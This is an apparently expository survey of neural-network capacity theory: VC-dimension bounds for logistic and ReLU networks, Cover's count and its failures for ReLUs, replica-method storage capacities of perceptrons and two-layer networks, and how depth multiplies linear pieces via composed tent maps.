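1. Shift each surface slightly, to the settings where the output is a small positive or negative number instead of zero. By Sard's theorem, almost every choice of shifts makes the intersections smooth. Any r surfaces then meet in a set of dimension W − r, if they meet at all, and more than W surfaces never meet.
2. Let B be a number such that no intersection has more than B separate pieces. A theorem that Hugh Warren published in 1968 limits the number of regions by the total number of pieces of all intersections, which is at most B(2eN/W)^W.
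3. To shatter the points, the network needs 2^N regions. Solving for N shows that the VC dimension is at most 2 log₂ B + 16W.
4. For B, use a theorem by Askold Khovanskii on equations built from polynomials and exponentials. It limits the number of pieces in terms of the number of variables, the degrees and the number of exponentials, however large the coefficients are. An intersection involves at most W points, and each of the network's k units, counting the output, adds one exponential per point, which makes up to kW exponentials. Khovanskii's limit for q exponentials contains the factor 2^(q(q−1)/2), so log₂ B is about (kW)²/2.

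The VC dimension of a logistic network is therefore at most of order (kW)². Since the number of units k can be comparable to the number of weights W, this bound is of order W⁴ in the worst case, whereas the bound for threshold networks is of order W log W.

The bound is very loose in practice. For three logistic units on points in the plane, with 13 parameters, the full formula gives about 4,460, while Sontag's lower bound is 11. For the network of 17 hidden units and 52,259 weights that fits 50,000 points, it gives about 885 billion, compared with 587,000 for threshold units. Karpinski and Macintyre expected a variant of their method to improve the bound. Pascal Koiran and Sontag later built sigmoid networks whose VC dimension grows like W², so it can exceed the order W log W.

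If one network can compute every logic function of n binary inputs, given the right weights, it shatters the set of all 2^n inputs. Even a loose polynomial bound then implies that its number of weights must grow exponentially with n, at least like 2^(n/4).

The method also covers activation functions other than the logistic. It requires a Pfaffian chain, a sequence of functions in which the derivative of each is a polynomial in the variables, the function itself and the functions before it. The logistic function qualifies because σ′ = σ − σ², and so does tanh, whose derivative is 1 − tanh². Sine and cosine don't, because the derivative of each involves the other, so neither can come first. If the network's output is a polynomial of degree p in the weights, a result by John Milnor gives B = 2(2p)^W. Then log₂ B is only about W log₂(2p), and the VC dimension depends on how fast the degree grows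 from layer to layer.

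## Where the classical arguments stop working for ReLU units

Yun and colleagues judge that older studies of capacity give only limited insight into deep ReLU networks, because those studies deal with shallow networks and units such as sigmoids. Each classical argument relies on some property of threshold or sigmoid units that a ReLU lacks. Yun and colleagues are right about the upper bounds on capacity, some of which are false for ReLU networks, but too harsh about the constructions, most of which still work after being modified.

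### Real-valued outputs and the product of counts

Baum and Haussler's upper bound does not carry over to ReLU networks because their method needs each unit to output one bit per point. A ReLU outputs a real number, so the next unit's inputs change continuously with the weights.

Suppose a network has one hidden unit, whose weighted sum is positive at each of six points in general position in the plane. If it is a threshold unit, it outputs 1 at every point, so the output unit must give all the points the same label, which allows only two dichotomies. A ReLU outputs the six sums themselves. For fixed hidden weights, the output unit can only separate the points with larger sums from those with smaller sums, which gives at most C(6, 2) = 12 dichotomies. But rotating the hidden weight vector changes the order of the sums, and a large enough bias keeps the unit active at every point. By varying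 the weights and bias in this way, the network can produce all 32 dichotomies that a line can produce.

The hidden unit was active at all six points throughout, so a list of active units does not determine the table. The count for each later layer must therefore account for the weights of earlier layers as well as its own. Using this kind of count, Peter Bartlett and colleagues found an upper bound on the VC dimension of order WL log W, compared with W log W for threshold networks. The two bounds grow at the same rate when the number of layers is fixed, so the difference matters only in deep networks.

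The limit on label changes along a line fails for the same reason. A first layer of k threshold units can tell apart at most k + 1 points on a line. Vershynin uses this to explain why threshold networks need a minimum distance between points while ReLU networks need only distinct points. One ReLU that is active at all the points passes on their positions, so it keeps any number of them distinct.

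### Inactive units and general position

Cover's formula requires general position, and a ReLU layer can destroy it by sending every point on a unit's inactive side to zero. For example, consider a network with one hidden unit applied to the points −2, −1, 1 and 2 on a line. The unit has fixed weights and output h, and training adjusts only the readout, c₀ + c₁h. The readout depends on the input only through h, so if h takes u different values at the four points, the network can produce C(u, 2) = 2u dichotomies.

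| Hidden unit | Outputs at −2, −1, 1, 2 | Separable dichotomies, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| max(0, x) | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 6 |
| max(0, x + 3) | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 8 |
| Logistic function of x | 0.12, 0.27, 0.73, 0.88 | 8 |

The unit max(0, x) gives −2 and −1 the same output, which rules out the sign patterns +, −, −, − and −, +, +, + on the points −2, −1, 1 and 2. For the unit max(0, x + b), the number of possible patterns is 8 if b > 1, 6 if −1 < b ≤ 1, 4 if −2 < b ≤ −1, and 2 if b ≤ −2, where the unit is inactive at all four points. A logistic unit allows 8 patterns for every bias and every non-zero weight.

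Häberle and Bölcskei's bounds for dependent vectors apply to the two degenerate cases. In both, the vectors (1, h) span two dimensions, but some coincide, so the Kruskal rank is 1. The counts in these cases, 4 and 6, lie strictly between C(4, 1) = 2 and C(4, 2) = 8, as the bounds require.

Drawing the points at random does not restore general position. If four points come from a smooth distribution that is symmetric about 0, the outputs of max(0, x) are all different only when at most one point is negative. The chance of that is 5/16, whereas the logistic unit gives four different outputs with probability 1. If training can also adjust the hidden weights, all three kinds of unit reach 8 dichotomies, because training can move the step or the corner past any point. The problem therefore affects only arguments that fix the hidden weights in advance or draw them at random.

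### Random hidden weights and singular matrices

One such argument shows that N random logistic units can fit any real targets at N distinct points, because the N × N matrix H of their outputs is invertible with probability 1. For ReLUs, H is singular with positive probability even when N = 2.

Let the points be −1 and 1, and let each of two ReLUs have a weight a and a bias b drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The sums at the two points, b − a and b + a, are then independent, and each is negative half the time. A unit is therefore inactive at both points, active only at −1, active only at 1, or active at both, with probability 1/4 each. H is singular if at least one unit is inactive at both points (probability 7/16), if both units are active only at −1 (1/16), or if both are active only at 1 (1/16). The probability that H is singular is therefore 9/16, or about 56%.

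The proof for logistic units varies the bias of one unit and requires that unit's column of H to lie in a given hyperplane through the origin only at isolated values of the bias. This fails for a ReLU, whose column is zero for every bias below some value and so lies in every such hyperplane over a whole range. If units are active at every point, their columns are all weighted sums of the d coordinates and a constant, so they span at most d + 1 dimensions however many units there are. According to Yun and colleagues, Guang-Bin Huang's two-layer sigmoid construction does not carry over because of the flat regions, and they choose the weights by hand.

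More random units make up for the loss. With m random ReLUs on the same two points, the chance that their outputs fail to span both dimensions is 2^(1−m) + (m − 1)/4^m, which is below 1% for eight units. If the weights are chosen well, N units are enough for N points with any activation function that is not a polynomial, as Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*. Sums of sufficiently many such units can approximate any continuous function, so the columns of all possible units span the whole N-dimensional space, and some N of them form a basis. The rank argument therefore holds for ReLUs with some weights, but not with almost all weights.

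Huang and Babri's theorem, which also needs only N units, excludes the ReLU because their proof scales up the weights, and an unbounded function may then grow too fast. But a ReLU needs no scaling, because it reaches its limit of 0 exactly. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, build a triangular matrix from this property:

1. Choose a direction a along which the N points have different positions s = a·x, and number the points so that s₁ < s₂ < … < s_N.
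2. Choose numbers b₁ < s₁ < b₂ < s₂ < … < b_N < s_N, and let hidden unit i compute max(0, s − bᵢ).
3. Unit i outputs 0 at all earlier points and sᵢ − bᵢ, which is positive, at point i. The matrix of outputs is therefore triangular with no zeros on its diagonal, so it is invertible.
4. Find the output weights one at a time, starting with the first point, where only the first unit is active.

The construction also works if each b from the second onwards equals the position of the previous point. For the points −2, −1, 1, 2 and the alternating targets 1, −1, 1, −1, one solution of this kind is

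f(x) = max(0, x + 3) − 3 max(0, x + 2) + 3 max(0, x + 1) − 3 max(0, x − 1)

Its graph joins the four targets with straight lines.

The parameters are N biases, N output weights and the d coordinates of a, or 2N + d in all. For 50,000 points with 3,072 coordinates, that is 103,072. This counts the direction a once, although all the hidden units use it. An ordinary network with one hidden layer stores a separate copy for each unit, so it has 154 million parameters, as many as the random logistic network. Zhang and colleagues also give a deep version, in which each layer handles the points in one interval of the line and the network selects the output for the interval that contains the input. With L layers, the width falls to order N/L, and the number of weights stays of order N + d.

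### Two ReLUs for one threshold unit

On a finite set of points, two ReLUs can replace a threshold unit exactly. Let t be the weighted sum of a threshold unit, and let m be the smallest positive value of t at any of the N points. The expression

[max(0, t) − max(0, t − m)] / m

equals 0 when t is at most 0 and equals 1 when t is at least m. No point has a sum between 0 and m, so the two ReLUs together reproduce the unit's output at every point. The units in the next layer then receive the same sums as before, and the replacement can continue layer by layer.

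Every threshold construction for finite data therefore works with ReLUs at twice the width. Baum's network for 50,000 points in general position needs 34 ReLUs instead of 17 threshold units. The deep networks of Rajput and colleagues carry over in the same way, as does Maass's network, which has a VC dimension of order W log W. Doubling the width of two neighbouring hidden layers quadruples the number of weights between them, which changes the constants but not the rates of growth.

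Yun and colleagues write the piecewise-linear sigmoid as max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t − 1) − 1, a related identity that holds for every t and not only on a finite sample. Sontag's result for k such sigmoids therefore implies that 2k ReLUs can produce any labels on every set of 2k points.

The simulation can require very large weights, because m may be tiny. Bubeck and colleagues measure the size of a network by its total weight, which is the sum over hidden units of the absolute output weight times the length of the vector of input weights and bias. For N random points on a sphere with random labels, a ReLU version of Baum's network has a total weight of at least order N²/√d. Bubeck and colleagues prove that some data sets need a total weight of order √N, and for well-spread points they construct a network with a total weight close to this. Their network uses about N/d units, up to logarithmic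 factors, but fits the labels only approximately.

### What ReLUs can do that threshold units cannot

Threshold units cannot imitate ReLUs in return, as arbitrary real targets make clear. In Baum's construction, a slab between two parallel hyperplanes contains d of the points. Bubeck and colleagues replace each of the slab's two threshold units with a pair of ReLUs whose weights differ slightly:

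[max(0, (u + εv)·x − b) − max(0, u·x − b)] / ε

For small enough ε, this equals v·x at every data point with u·x > b, and 0 at every data point with u·x < b. Madden and Thrampoulidis used the same construction for smooth units, where it holds only approximately. The difference between two such pairs, one for each boundary of the slab, equals v·x at the d points in the slab and 0 at all the others. We can then choose the d coordinates of v to fit d real targets.

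This takes four ReLUs for every d points, or 68 for the 50,000 points. The published proof has a small gap because it assumes that the d points are linearly independent. Points in general position can still lie on a hyperplane through the origin, which makes d of them linearly dependent. Shifting the bias of one ReLU in each pair by a small amount fixes this by adding a constant to v·x.

A network with one hidden layer of k threshold units needs far more units for the same task. Its hidden layer can produce only finitely many tables of outputs at the N points, which is the fact that makes Baum and Haussler's count possible. For each table, the possible network outputs form a space of at most k + 1 dimensions. Finitely many such spaces cannot cover the N-dimensional space of targets unless k + 1 is at least N, so fitting 50,000 arbitrary real targets requires at least 49,999 threshold units.

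Because the simulation works in only one direction, an upper limit for threshold networks does not automatically apply to ReLU networks. For example, Kowalczyk's result that extra hidden layers do not raise the limit of 2(dk + 1) points depends on the first layer's output being constant between its hyperplanes. The output of a ReLU layer still varies between those hyperplanes, so later layers can divide the space further.

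The lower limit on parameters from Sard's theorem still holds for ReLU networks. At N fixed points, the network's outputs are polynomials in its W parameters on each of finitely many pieces of parameter space. If W is less than N, the outputs from each piece have zero volume in the N-dimensional space of targets, and so do the outputs from all the pieces together. The limit is slightly stronger than for sigmoids. Doubling a ReLU's input weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the network's output unchanged, so each hidden unit has one redundant parameter. A single hidden layer therefore needs k(d + 1) + 1 to be at least N. For the 50,000 points, this means at least 17 ReLUs, a quarter of the 68 that Bubeck and colleagues use.

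### Cover's count for frozen features

Cover's count still applies to a ReLU network if training adjusts only the final weighted sum, because the outputs of the last hidden layer are then fixed features. With k units in that layer, exactly C(N, k + 1) dichotomies are separable if the feature vectors are in general position, and whether they are depends on the activation function.

In *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) derive the capacity of such features without assuming general position. As in their work on low-dimensional data, the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that the feature vectors span in any region of non-zero volume. If the features are analytic functions, as they are for logistic or tanh units, the feature vectors from every such region span as many dimensions as those from the whole space. A layer of k random logistic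 units then has a capacity of 2(k + 1).

A frozen ReLU network of any depth divides the input space into regions, and within each region every unit is either always active or always inactive. Every feature there is a weighted sum of the d coordinates plus a constant, so the feature vectors span at most d + 1 dimensions. By Cover's theorem, the capacity for points within one region is at most 2(d + 1), the same as for a hyperplane in the original space. With ten inputs and 1,000 frozen units, it is at most 22, compared with 2,002 for logistic units.

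This limit comes from the worst case, in which all the points fall into one region. Points scattered over many regions can still have feature vectors in general position, and Cover's formula then gives the exact count. The figure of 22 therefore applies to tightly clustered data and need not hold for spread-out data.

A region where every unit is inactive lowers the capacity further, to 2. All its points have the same feature vector, so only two dichotomies of them are possible. Häberle and Bölcskei give an extreme example, a map that leaves most points unchanged but sends one region to zero. Without a constant feature, this map has capacity 0, although its VC dimension is the same as if no region were sent to zero.

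Wendel's formula gives the probability that k random ReLUs without biases have such a region, where all of them are inactive. The region exists exactly when the units' weight vectors lie in one hemisphere, which has probability C(k, d)/2^k. With ten inputs, this probability is 1 for up to ten units, 1/2 for 20 units, and about 1 in 1,900 for 40 units.

The scattering networks in Häberle and Bölcskei's paper classify images and sounds with fixed filters and a fixed nonlinear function, and only the final linear classifier learns from data. The choice of nonlinear function strongly affects how many dimensions the outputs span. Suppose each signal has 25 complex numbers and each of four filters passes five neighbouring frequencies. Squaring the magnitudes of the filtered signals creates only nine possible frequencies per filter, so the four outputs together span 36 dimensions. The magnitude itself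 is not a polynomial, and taking it without squaring creates all 25 frequencies per filter, so the outputs span 100 dimensions.

After the final smoothing filter, the squaring network has a capacity of 60 points with one layer and 84 with two. Further layers add nothing because their outputs are zero. The general theorem on non-polynomial functions does not cover functions that are polynomial on part of their domain, so it does not apply to the ReLU, which is linear on each side of zero.

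Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, consider whole regions of points instead of finite samples. They prove that if each class is a finite union of convex pieces, and the pieces meet certain geometric conditions, two sufficiently wide random ReLU layers are very likely to make the two classes linearly separable. Without those conditions, depth may not help. Their counterexample uses three strips in the plane that extend to infinity in the x₁ direction. One class is the strip with x₂ between −1/2 and 1/2, and the other is the two strips with x₂ between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1.

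Random ReLU layers fail on these strips with probability 1 at every finite depth and width. Far enough along the strips, the x₁ term determines whether each unit is active, so all three strips lie in one linear region. A linear function that is positive on both outer strips there is also positive between them. Hand-picked weights solve the problem, because max(0, x₂ − 3/4) + max(0, −x₂ − 3/4) is 0 on the middle strip and at least 1/4 on the others. These two units give x₁ zero weight, which happens with probability 0 when weights are random.

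### Cover's theorem as an explanation of generative AI

Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, uses Cover's theorem to explain why generative AI works. Levin argues that a threshold unit in a high-dimensional space can separate almost any configuration of points, and that the layers of a deep network prepare the data for this last step. The theorem supports only part of this argument. Cover showed that mapping points to more features makes more dichotomies separable, and the final layer of a classifier is a linear readout.

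When there are twice as many points as dimensions, exactly half of the dichotomies are separable, whereas Levin states that a hyperplane in 1,000 dimensions can separate virtually any configuration of up to 2,000 points. The separable fraction approaches 1 as the dimension grows only if the number of points stays clearly below twice the dimension. This phase transition depends on the number of points per dimension, although Levin describes the dimension as its single parameter. At three points per dimension, hyperplanes through the origin can separate 12 of the 64 dichotomies, or 19%, in two dimensions, and practically none in 1,000. The 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 have about 16 points per dimension, so Cover's formula gives almost no chance of separating random labels on that many points in general position.

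Extra coordinates help only if they are not linear functions of the old ones. Levin remarks that "exclusive or" is impossible for a threshold unit in two dimensions and trivial in two thousand. But a linear map into 2,000 dimensions leaves the four points in a plane, where hyperplanes still separate only 14 of the 16 dichotomies. Levin's worked example succeeds because its third coordinate is the product of the other two, a curved feature in Cover's sense.

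The paper calls the ReLU "merely a threshold at zero", but on the four points above, a threshold at zero allows four dichotomies and a ReLU with its corner in the same place allows six. Levin concedes that real data are not in general position and says the hidden layers should bring them closer to it. Levin also cites studies of trained networks in which classes become easier to separate from layer to layer. That improvement comes from training the hidden weights, and Cover's theorem applies only to the readout that follows.

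The most serious error is Levin's claim that a trained network with frozen weights gives varied responses because separating hyperplanes are abundant in high dimensions. Cover's formula counts the dichotomies of a fixed set of points over all possible weights. Once the weights are frozen, the network produces exactly one dichotomy of any set of points, whatever the dimension. Its outputs vary with the input because it computes a non-constant function, which even a single threshold unit with one-dimensional input can do.

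## Random patterns in wide two-layer networks

Cover's count is exact only when the hidden weights are fixed. When training also adjusts them, methods from statistical physics can estimate how many random data points, which physicists call patterns, a network with one hidden layer can typically fit. The storage capacity is this number per weight in the limit of very many inputs, and it depends strongly on the activation function.

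### Gardner's volume of solutions

Elizabeth Gardner introduced the method in 1988. Take a threshold unit with d weights and no bias, and N random patterns with coin-toss labels. Only the direction of the weight vector affects the labels, so the weight vectors can all lie on one sphere. The calculation has four steps:

1. Let Z be the fraction of the sphere whose weight vectors give every pattern its correct label. Each labelling has its own region of weight space, and Z is the relative size of that region. Cover counted the regions, while Gardner measured them.
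2. Average the logarithm of Z over the random patterns and labels.
3. Let N and d grow together, with a fixed number α = N/d of patterns per weight.
4. Find the α at which the average of ln Z falls to minus infinity, which means that the volume vanishes. This α is the capacity.

The calculation must average ln Z rather than Z to describe typical sets of patterns. Any weight vector matches a random label with probability one half, so the average of Z is 2^(−N) for every N. Beyond the capacity, rare sets of patterns that still have solutions keep this average above zero.

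Averaging a logarithm directly is difficult, so Gardner used the replica method. As n tends to zero, (Z^n − 1)/n tends to ln Z. For a whole number n, Z^n is the fraction of groups of n weight vectors, called replicas, in which every vector fits the patterns. Its average depends only on the overlaps between the replicas, where the overlap of two weight vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. Gardner found a formula for whole numbers n and then extended it to n = 0, a step that has no general proof. In the simplest version, every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. As α increases, q rises from 0 and reaches 1 at the capacity, because only one direction is left.

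For a single threshold unit the result is 2, in agreement with Cover. The method also covers a stricter task, in which each weighted sum must have the right sign and a size of at least κ, called the margin. The sums are scaled so that they follow a standard normal distribution for random patterns. With φ for the standard normal density, Gardner's formula is

α(κ) = 1 / ∫ (κ + z)² φ(z) dz, with z running from −κ to infinity.

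At κ = 0 the integral is one half, so the capacity is 2. The capacity falls to 0.96 for a margin of 0.5 and to 0.52 for a margin of 1. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved the formula for all nonnegative margins. Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, notes that such proofs use the fact that the weight vectors satisfying all the conditions form a convex set, which has no separate pieces.

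### Weights of plus or minus one

If each weight can only be +1 or −1, there are 2^d weight vectors, and the volume becomes a count of those that fit all the patterns. Physicists call this unit the Ising perceptron. The average count is 2^d × 2^(−N), which falls below 1 above one pattern per weight, so the capacity is at most 1. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted in 1989 that the typical count reaches zero earlier, at about 0.833 patterns per weight. Between 0.833 and 1, a few unusual sets of patterns have so many solutions that the average stays large, while almost every set has none. Just below the capacity, where the solutions are about to run out, two typical solutions still differ in about 22% of their weights.

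A complete proof took until 2026. Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, proved the lower bound with the second-moment method, which uses the fact that a random count is positive with probability at least the square of its average divided by the average of its square. Applied directly, the method fails because the solutions gather around a centre that varies with the patterns, which makes this ratio tiny. Ding and Sun therefore approximated the centre with an iterative algorithm and counted only solutions in a suitable position relative to it. They proved that the perceptron reaches any number of patterns per weight below 0.833 with positive probability, and Sun later proved with Nakajima that this probability tends to 1.

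Huang proved the upper bound using an artificial model that fixes a centre first and then draws random patterns consistent with it. Above 0.833, the average number of solutions in this model tends to zero, and Huang showed that the conclusion carries over to ordinary random patterns.

Both proofs assumed that certain explicit functions never rise above zero, but only ordinary numerical calculations supported this. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) proved these assumptions with interval arithmetic, in which a computer encloses every number in a guaranteed range. The capacity lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both normally distributed inputs and inputs of ±1. *The Constructive Cavity Method for the Ising Perceptron* (Franchini, Concetti and Bardella, 2026) derives Krauth and Mézard's formula without the replica method, from the effect of adding one weight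 and a proportional number of patterns.

### Tree committees and the cost of a correction

The standard model of a wider network is the tree committee machine, which divides the d inputs among its k hidden units and so has d hidden weights in total. The output is the sign of

c₁g(t₁) + … + cₖg(tₖ)

where g is the activation function, t₁ to tₖ are the hidden units' weighted sums, and the output weights c are fixed at +1 or −1. For ReLUs, half of them are +1 and half −1, because ReLU outputs are never negative. Each hidden weight vector has a fixed length, chosen so that its weighted sum follows a standard normal distribution for random patterns. The calculations let d grow first and k afterwards.

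The simplest estimate of the capacity is an upper bound. For one pattern, draw t₁, …, tₖ as independent standard normal numbers, and let D be the squared distance from this list to the nearest list that produces the correct output. Stojnic (2024), in *Fixed width treelike neural networks capacity analysis*, proves that the capacity is at most 1 divided by the average of D. Roughly, this is because a good choice of the d weights can shift the hidden sums by a total squared distance of about d over all patterns, and the N patterns need a total of N times the average of D.

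For a single unit, D is 0 if t has the right sign, and t² otherwise. Its average is one half, which gives the capacity of 2. Requiring a margin κ changes D to (κ − t)² for every t below κ, and the bound becomes Gardner's formula.

The same rule applies to k sign units, meaning threshold units with outputs +1 and −1. Suppose k is 10,000 and the outputs add up to −100 when the label is +. The smallest correction flips the 50 negative units whose sums are closest to zero. These sums all lie within about 0.0125 of zero, so the total squared distance is only 0.0026. A typical correction flips on the order of √k units, each at a squared distance of order 1/k, so the average of D is of order 1/√k. The full calculation gives a capacity of √(72k/π) patterns per weight, or about 479 for 10,000 units.

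Physicists reached this estimate in the early 1990s with the simplest version of the replica method. The estimate exceeds Mitchison and Durbin's bound, which is about 19 patterns per weight for 10,000 hidden units, because the calculation assumes that all pairs of solutions have the same overlap.

Using a single overlap assumes that typical solutions form one connected region. Giorgio Parisi's method of replica symmetry breaking allows the solutions to split into separate regions, with a larger overlap between pairs from the same region than between pairs from different regions. Each region can be split again in the same way, any number of times.

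For sign units, Monasson and Zecchina's refined calculation gives a capacity of (16/π)√(ln k), or about 15.5 for 10,000 units. This grows more slowly than the Mitchison–Durbin bound, which grows like log k, so the capacity does not reach the bound, although Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina (2019), in *Properties of the geometry of solutions and capacity of multi-layer neural networks*, describe it as saturating the bound.

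### Finite capacity for ReLU and sigmoid units

Baldassi and colleagues found that the capacity of a tree of ReLUs stays finite however many hidden units it has. The quantity D explains the difference from sign units. A tiny shift can change a sign unit's output by 2 when its sum is near zero, but a ReLU's output changes by at most the size of the shift, so a large correction needs large shifts.

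This can be made exact for wide networks. Let V be the variance of g(t) for a standard normal t, and let M be the average of the squared slope g′(t)². The sum of the k outputs has variance kV, and it has the wrong sign half the time. The cheapest way to raise the sum by an amount S is to shift each t in proportion to its unit's slope, which costs S²/(kM). The average of D is therefore V/(2M), and the estimated capacity is

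α = 2M/V

For a ReLU, M is 1/2 and V is 1/2 − 1/(2π), so the estimated capacity is 2π/(π − 1), or about 2.934 patterns per weight. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021) derived this formula for a broad class of activation functions using the replica method in *Activation function dependence of the storage capacity of treelike neural networks*. M equals V for linear units and exceeds it for all others in the class, so the estimate for every nonlinear unit in the class is higher than the 2 patterns per weight of a single threshold unit.

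The condition for a finite capacity is that g is weakly differentiable and that g(t)² and g′(t)² have finite averages. A function is weakly differentiable if it can be recovered by integrating its slope, so it can have corners but not jumps. The ReLU and sigmoids such as tanh and the logistic function meet the condition. The sign function does not, although sigmoids resemble it.

Symmetry breaking lowers the finite values as well. With one level of breaking, Baldassi and colleagues obtain 2.664 for ReLUs. They first reported 2.92 because their numerical solver had converged to the unbroken solution, and corrected the figure after Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan's work. In *Exact full-RSB SAT/UNSAT transition in infinitely wide two-layer neural networks*, Annesi, Malatesta and Zamponi (2025) carried out the full calculation, using 100 levels of breaking. They tracked the reduced pressure, which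 grows without limit as α approaches the capacity. Its reciprocal falls almost linearly to zero, which puts the capacity at about 2.650.

| Hidden unit | One overlap | One level of breaking | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh | 2.356 | 2.306 | 2.305 |
| Error function (a sigmoid) | 2.451 | 2.375 | 2.373 |
| Swish (a smooth relative of the ReLU) | 2.424 | 2.386 | 2.384 |
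| ReLU | 2.934 | 2.664 | 2.650 |
| Quadratic, t² | 4 | 3.375 | – |

Stojnic (2024), in *Exact capacity of the wide hidden layer treelike neural networks*, used a different method and obtained 2.934, 2.664 and 2.653 for ReLUs at successive levels. The last value is close to the 2.650 of Annesi and colleagues, which makes a large error in their result unlikely, although they rely on the replica method and on an unproved scaling law for the pressure.

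When the weights are restricted to ±1, the choice of unit matters much less, because no such network can store more than one pattern per weight. Baldassi and colleagues calculate a capacity of 0.947 patterns per weight for wide trees of sign units and 0.904 for wide trees of ReLUs, compared with 0.833 for a single threshold unit.

### Small and fully connected networks

Stojnic's upper bounds also apply to small trees. For a tree with two ReLUs, output weights +1 and −1, and a pattern labelled +, the output is wrong exactly when t₂ is positive and larger than t₁. These points form a 135° wedge in the (t₁, t₂) plane. The squared distance from a point in the wedge to its nearer edge, counted as zero for points outside the wedge, averages 0.262, so the capacity is at most 3.81.

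The bound for ReLUs is highest at two units, whereas the bounds for sign units rise with k. It is 2 for one unit, 3.81 for two and 3.07 for four, and falls towards 2.934 as k grows. Stojnic takes this as a warning against widening the hidden layer without limit. These values are only upper bounds, so they do not prove that two units store more per weight than four.

In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives all d inputs, so there are kd hidden weights. Nishiyama and Ohzeki (2024), in *Solution Space and Storage Capacity of Fully Connected Two-Layer Neural Networks*, found that the capacity per weight stays finite here too, under the same kind of smoothness condition. The estimate with one overlap becomes

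α = 2(M − m²)/(V − m²)

where m is the average slope of the activation function. For ReLUs m is 1/2, and the capacity rises from 2.934 to 5.504. One level of symmetry breaking lowers it to 3.812. For the error function the two values are 7.223 and 4.186.

The gain comes from cancelling the linear parts of the hidden units' outputs. In a typical solution, the hidden weight vectors, each multiplied by its output weight, add up to almost zero. The linear parts together act like one threshold unit with d weights, which is of little use when the number of patterns is proportional to kd. Quadratic units have an average slope of zero, so they have no linear part to cancel, and their capacity is the same as in a tree. It is 4 assuming replica symmetry and 3.375 with one step of replica symmetry breaking.

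Exchanging two hidden units that have the same output weight turns one solution into another. For ReLUs, Nishiyama and Ohzeki find that both solutions lie in the same connected region below about 0.90 patterns per weight, and that the solutions split into separate regions above that. For the error function, the split is abrupt and occurs at about 4.14 patterns per weight.

### What the model leaves out

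The finite capacities depend on the fixed lengths of the weight vectors. Making the weights ten times longer turns the error function into a steeper sigmoid, erf(10t), and raises the estimate with one overlap from 2.45 to 13.6. If training could lengthen the weights without limit, sigmoid units could approximate sign units as closely as necessary, and the capacity would grow at least as fast as √(ln k).

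Lengthening the weight vector of a ReLU only scales its output. But two ReLUs with the same inputs can reproduce a threshold unit exactly on a finite set of points if they have biases and suitable output weights, which may be very large. A fully connected network of 2k such ReLUs can therefore fit whatever k sign units can, with about twice as many weights. Xiong and colleagues calculated that fully connected sign units store a number of patterns per weight that grows like √(ln k), so the ReLU network must store at least about half that number. The value of 3.8 therefore applies to networks with fixed output weights, weight vectors of fixed length and no biases. This construction is impossible in a tree, because no two of its hidden units share inputs.

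The patterns also differ from real data because their coordinates are independent and their labels are random. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan studied one simple variation, in which the inputs are mostly zero. As the inputs become very sparse, the one-overlap capacity of tanh and error-function trees drops to 2, the value for a single threshold unit, while that of ReLU trees does not change.

The two-layer results also leave out the effect of depth. Hajime Yoshino used the replica method to calculate that the capacity of networks whose layers all have the same width grows exponentially with the number of layers. Nishiyama and Ohzeki point out that the growth cannot be exponential for a network with a single output, because its storage capacity is less than twice its VC dimension, which grows at most polynomially with depth.

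## Why depth multiplies the capacity of ReLU networks

Along a straight line, a threshold network's output jumps at most once for each first-layer unit, no matter how many layers follow. With two such units, the output has at most two jumps and three constant stretches.

This rules out good approximations of even simple functions. Kong and colleagues prove that when a threshold network approximates a continuous function along a line, its largest error is at least the function's range divided by twice the number of stretches on which the network is constant. A threshold network with two first-layer units therefore misses f(x) = x by at least 1/6 somewhere between 0 and 1, however many layers it has. One ReLU reproduces this function exactly on that interval, because max(0, x) = x for x ≥ 0. Later ReLU layers can still use x, so they can add corners to the output where no first-layer unit has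 one.

### Folding a line

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, shows how quickly the bends can multiply. The building block is the tent map, which takes two ReLUs:

m(x) = 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2)

The graph of the tent map m(x) rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at x = 1. Feeding m(x) into a second copy of the map produces two tents, each half as wide, because m(x) covers the whole interval from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, and covers it again in reverse as x goes from 1/2 to 1. A third copy doubles the number of tents again.

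| x | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 3/4 | 7/8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One map | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two maps | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three maps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Composing three maps takes three hidden layers of two units each, and the resulting graph has eight linear pieces. If the output layer subtracts 1/2, the output changes sign eight times, so the network can give alternating labels to the nine points in the table. A threshold network with two first-layer units can change sign at most twice, and one that labels the same points would need eight first-layer units.

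Each further layer of two ReLUs doubles the number of pieces, whereas each extra ReLU in a single hidden layer adds only one. On any stretch of the line where all the outputs of one layer are linear, the weighted sum into each unit of the next layer is also linear, so it crosses zero at most once and creates at most one corner. A layer of w units therefore cuts the stretch into at most w + 1 parts, and L hidden layers of width w produce at most (w + 1)^L pieces, a bound that grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

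A ReLU network that composes 20 tent maps has 40 hidden units and computes a function with 1,048,576 linear pieces. A network with one hidden layer would need 1,048,575 units for that many pieces, and one with two hidden layers of equal width would need at least 1,023 units in each.

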